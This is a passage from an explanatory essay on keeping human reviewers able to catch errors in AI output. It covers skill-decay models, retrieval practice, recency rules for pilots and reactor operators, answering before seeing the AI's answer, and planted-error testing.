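The organization still had good reason to buy the better checker, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weak one. But it can't claim that its staff are a reliable backup. Keeping them skilled enough to catch at least half of the errors during any interruption would raise its costs by about 15%.

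A promise to retrain people isn't enough if training takes a long time. If skill falls by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, reviewers would need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

These figures illustrate how the model works and don't predict what will happen in a real office. The model may also overestimate the collapse, because it assumes that people lose the same share of their skill in every period. If part of a reviewer's knowledge lasts for decades, as the Spanish study suggests, the reviewer will still have some left when the checker fails.

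In other ways, the model may be too optimistic. It leaves out automation bias and any blind spots that reviewers and the checker share. An AI checker may also keep running while it misses a new kind of error, so nobody knows that the reviewers need to compensate.

### Small differences that grow

Two other models from 2026 suggest that small differences in skill could lead to large differences in how people work.

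Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The worker's choice depends on how reliably they detect AI errors for a given effort and how efficiently they do the task themselves. Near certain thresholds, a tiny difference in either ability can completely change that choice.

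Someone who gets slightly better at checking may therefore switch from doing the work to delegating it, even though they still miss too many errors for the employer to benefit. This can happen without any bias, because delegation has different benefits and drawbacks for the worker and the employer. The switch is sudden partly because the model assumes that delegating twice as much work brings twice the benefit. If each further task delegated adds less net benefit than the last, people change more gradually.

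*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models how AI assistance affects skill over time. In the model, people gain skill through effort and lose it at a fixed rate. AI assistance reduces the effort they need, so their skill tends to fall. If people also differ in how well they deal with unreliable AI output, the workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one. Those who start with an advantage put in more effort and pull further ahead.

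Neither model shows how large these effects are in practice, but both suggest that an average can hide a serious problem. An office whose reviewers catch 60% of errors on average might have some who catch nearly all of them and others who barely check.

### Retrieval practice

Trying to recall something strengthens memory more than reading it again. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, some students read a passage twice, while others read it once and then wrote down what they remembered. Those who had read it twice recalled slightly more after five minutes (81% compared with 75%) but less after a week (42% compared with 56%).

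Spreading practice out also helps. In a randomized trial published in 2007, Price Kerfoot and colleagues found that spaced teaching improved medical students' retention of clinical knowledge.

Reviewers could take short quizzes every few weeks to retain the knowledge they need to suspect an error. A doctor might practise the findings that separate similar diseases, and a transport official might practise estimating the cost of a depot. Memorizing exact figures that are easy to look up would be a poor use of the time. None of this evidence comes from people who review AI output, and reviewers who remember more facts might still miss errors that contradict those facts.

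### Regular work without AI

Some industries require recent practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise responding to abnormal events. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

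Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total experience did. However, pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways.

The practice also has to cover the skills at risk. Take-offs and landings don't necessarily exercise the navigation skills that gave Casner's pilots trouble. The pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. An official who writes one simple briefing a month without AI might similarly not be practising the skills at risk.

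Employers also need to record how much practice people get. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Exercises can sometimes replace real work. In medical education, deliberate practice on simulators has taught some skills better than traditional clinical training. Reviewers could similarly work through old cases without AI and then compare their answers with the correct ones.

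No study has properly tested whether regular unaided work keeps people who review AI output skilled. The Polish colonoscopy centres turned their AI system off on some days, but doctors' unaided detection rate still fell, for reasons that remain unclear. Some time without AI may therefore not be enough to maintain skill.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers could also practise during ordinary work by writing down their own answer before they see the AI system's. An official might list the main costs of electric buses before opening the AI's briefing, and would be more likely to notice that it leaves out the chargers. Listing the costs makes the official recall what they know, and comparing the list with the briefing gives some feedback, though the feedback will be misleading if the briefing is wrong.

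In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before relying on an AI system reduced how often they followed its wrong advice. However, people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, some doctors still gave up a right answer even though they had answered first.

These experiments tested whether people resist bad advice at the time, not whether they keep their skills over months or years. Answering first also uses up some of the time AI saves. An office could limit the lost time by having reviewers answer first on only one task in ten, chosen at random so that they can't save their effort for the cases they expect to count.

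### Planted errors

Airport security screeners rarely see a real bomb, so software adds false images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then learns that it was a test. These tests give screeners practice and feedback. Screeners also see threats more often, which should make them less likely to miss one. Supervisors can also see who needs more training.

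Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people review AI output, as *DeepFact* did with specialists, but they haven't shown that regular tests keep reviewers skilled. An office that planted errors in its AI-written reports would also have to remove them all before anyone used the reports.

Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers with the automated checker, reviewers without it, and the checker alone. If the reviewers have a d'² of 2.7 without the checker and the checker has 6.25, together they should reach about 9. If they score much lower, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they shouldn't, or missing the same errors it misses.

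Such tests need many items. Even with 100 wrong items and 100 correct ones, the estimate of a reviewer's d' would have a standard error of about 0.25. An office that planted one error per working day would need about five months to collect that many wrong items, and the result still couldn't reliably show a small decline. The office could get a clearer answer sooner by combining several reviewers' results, but it might then overlook a reviewer who has stopped checking.
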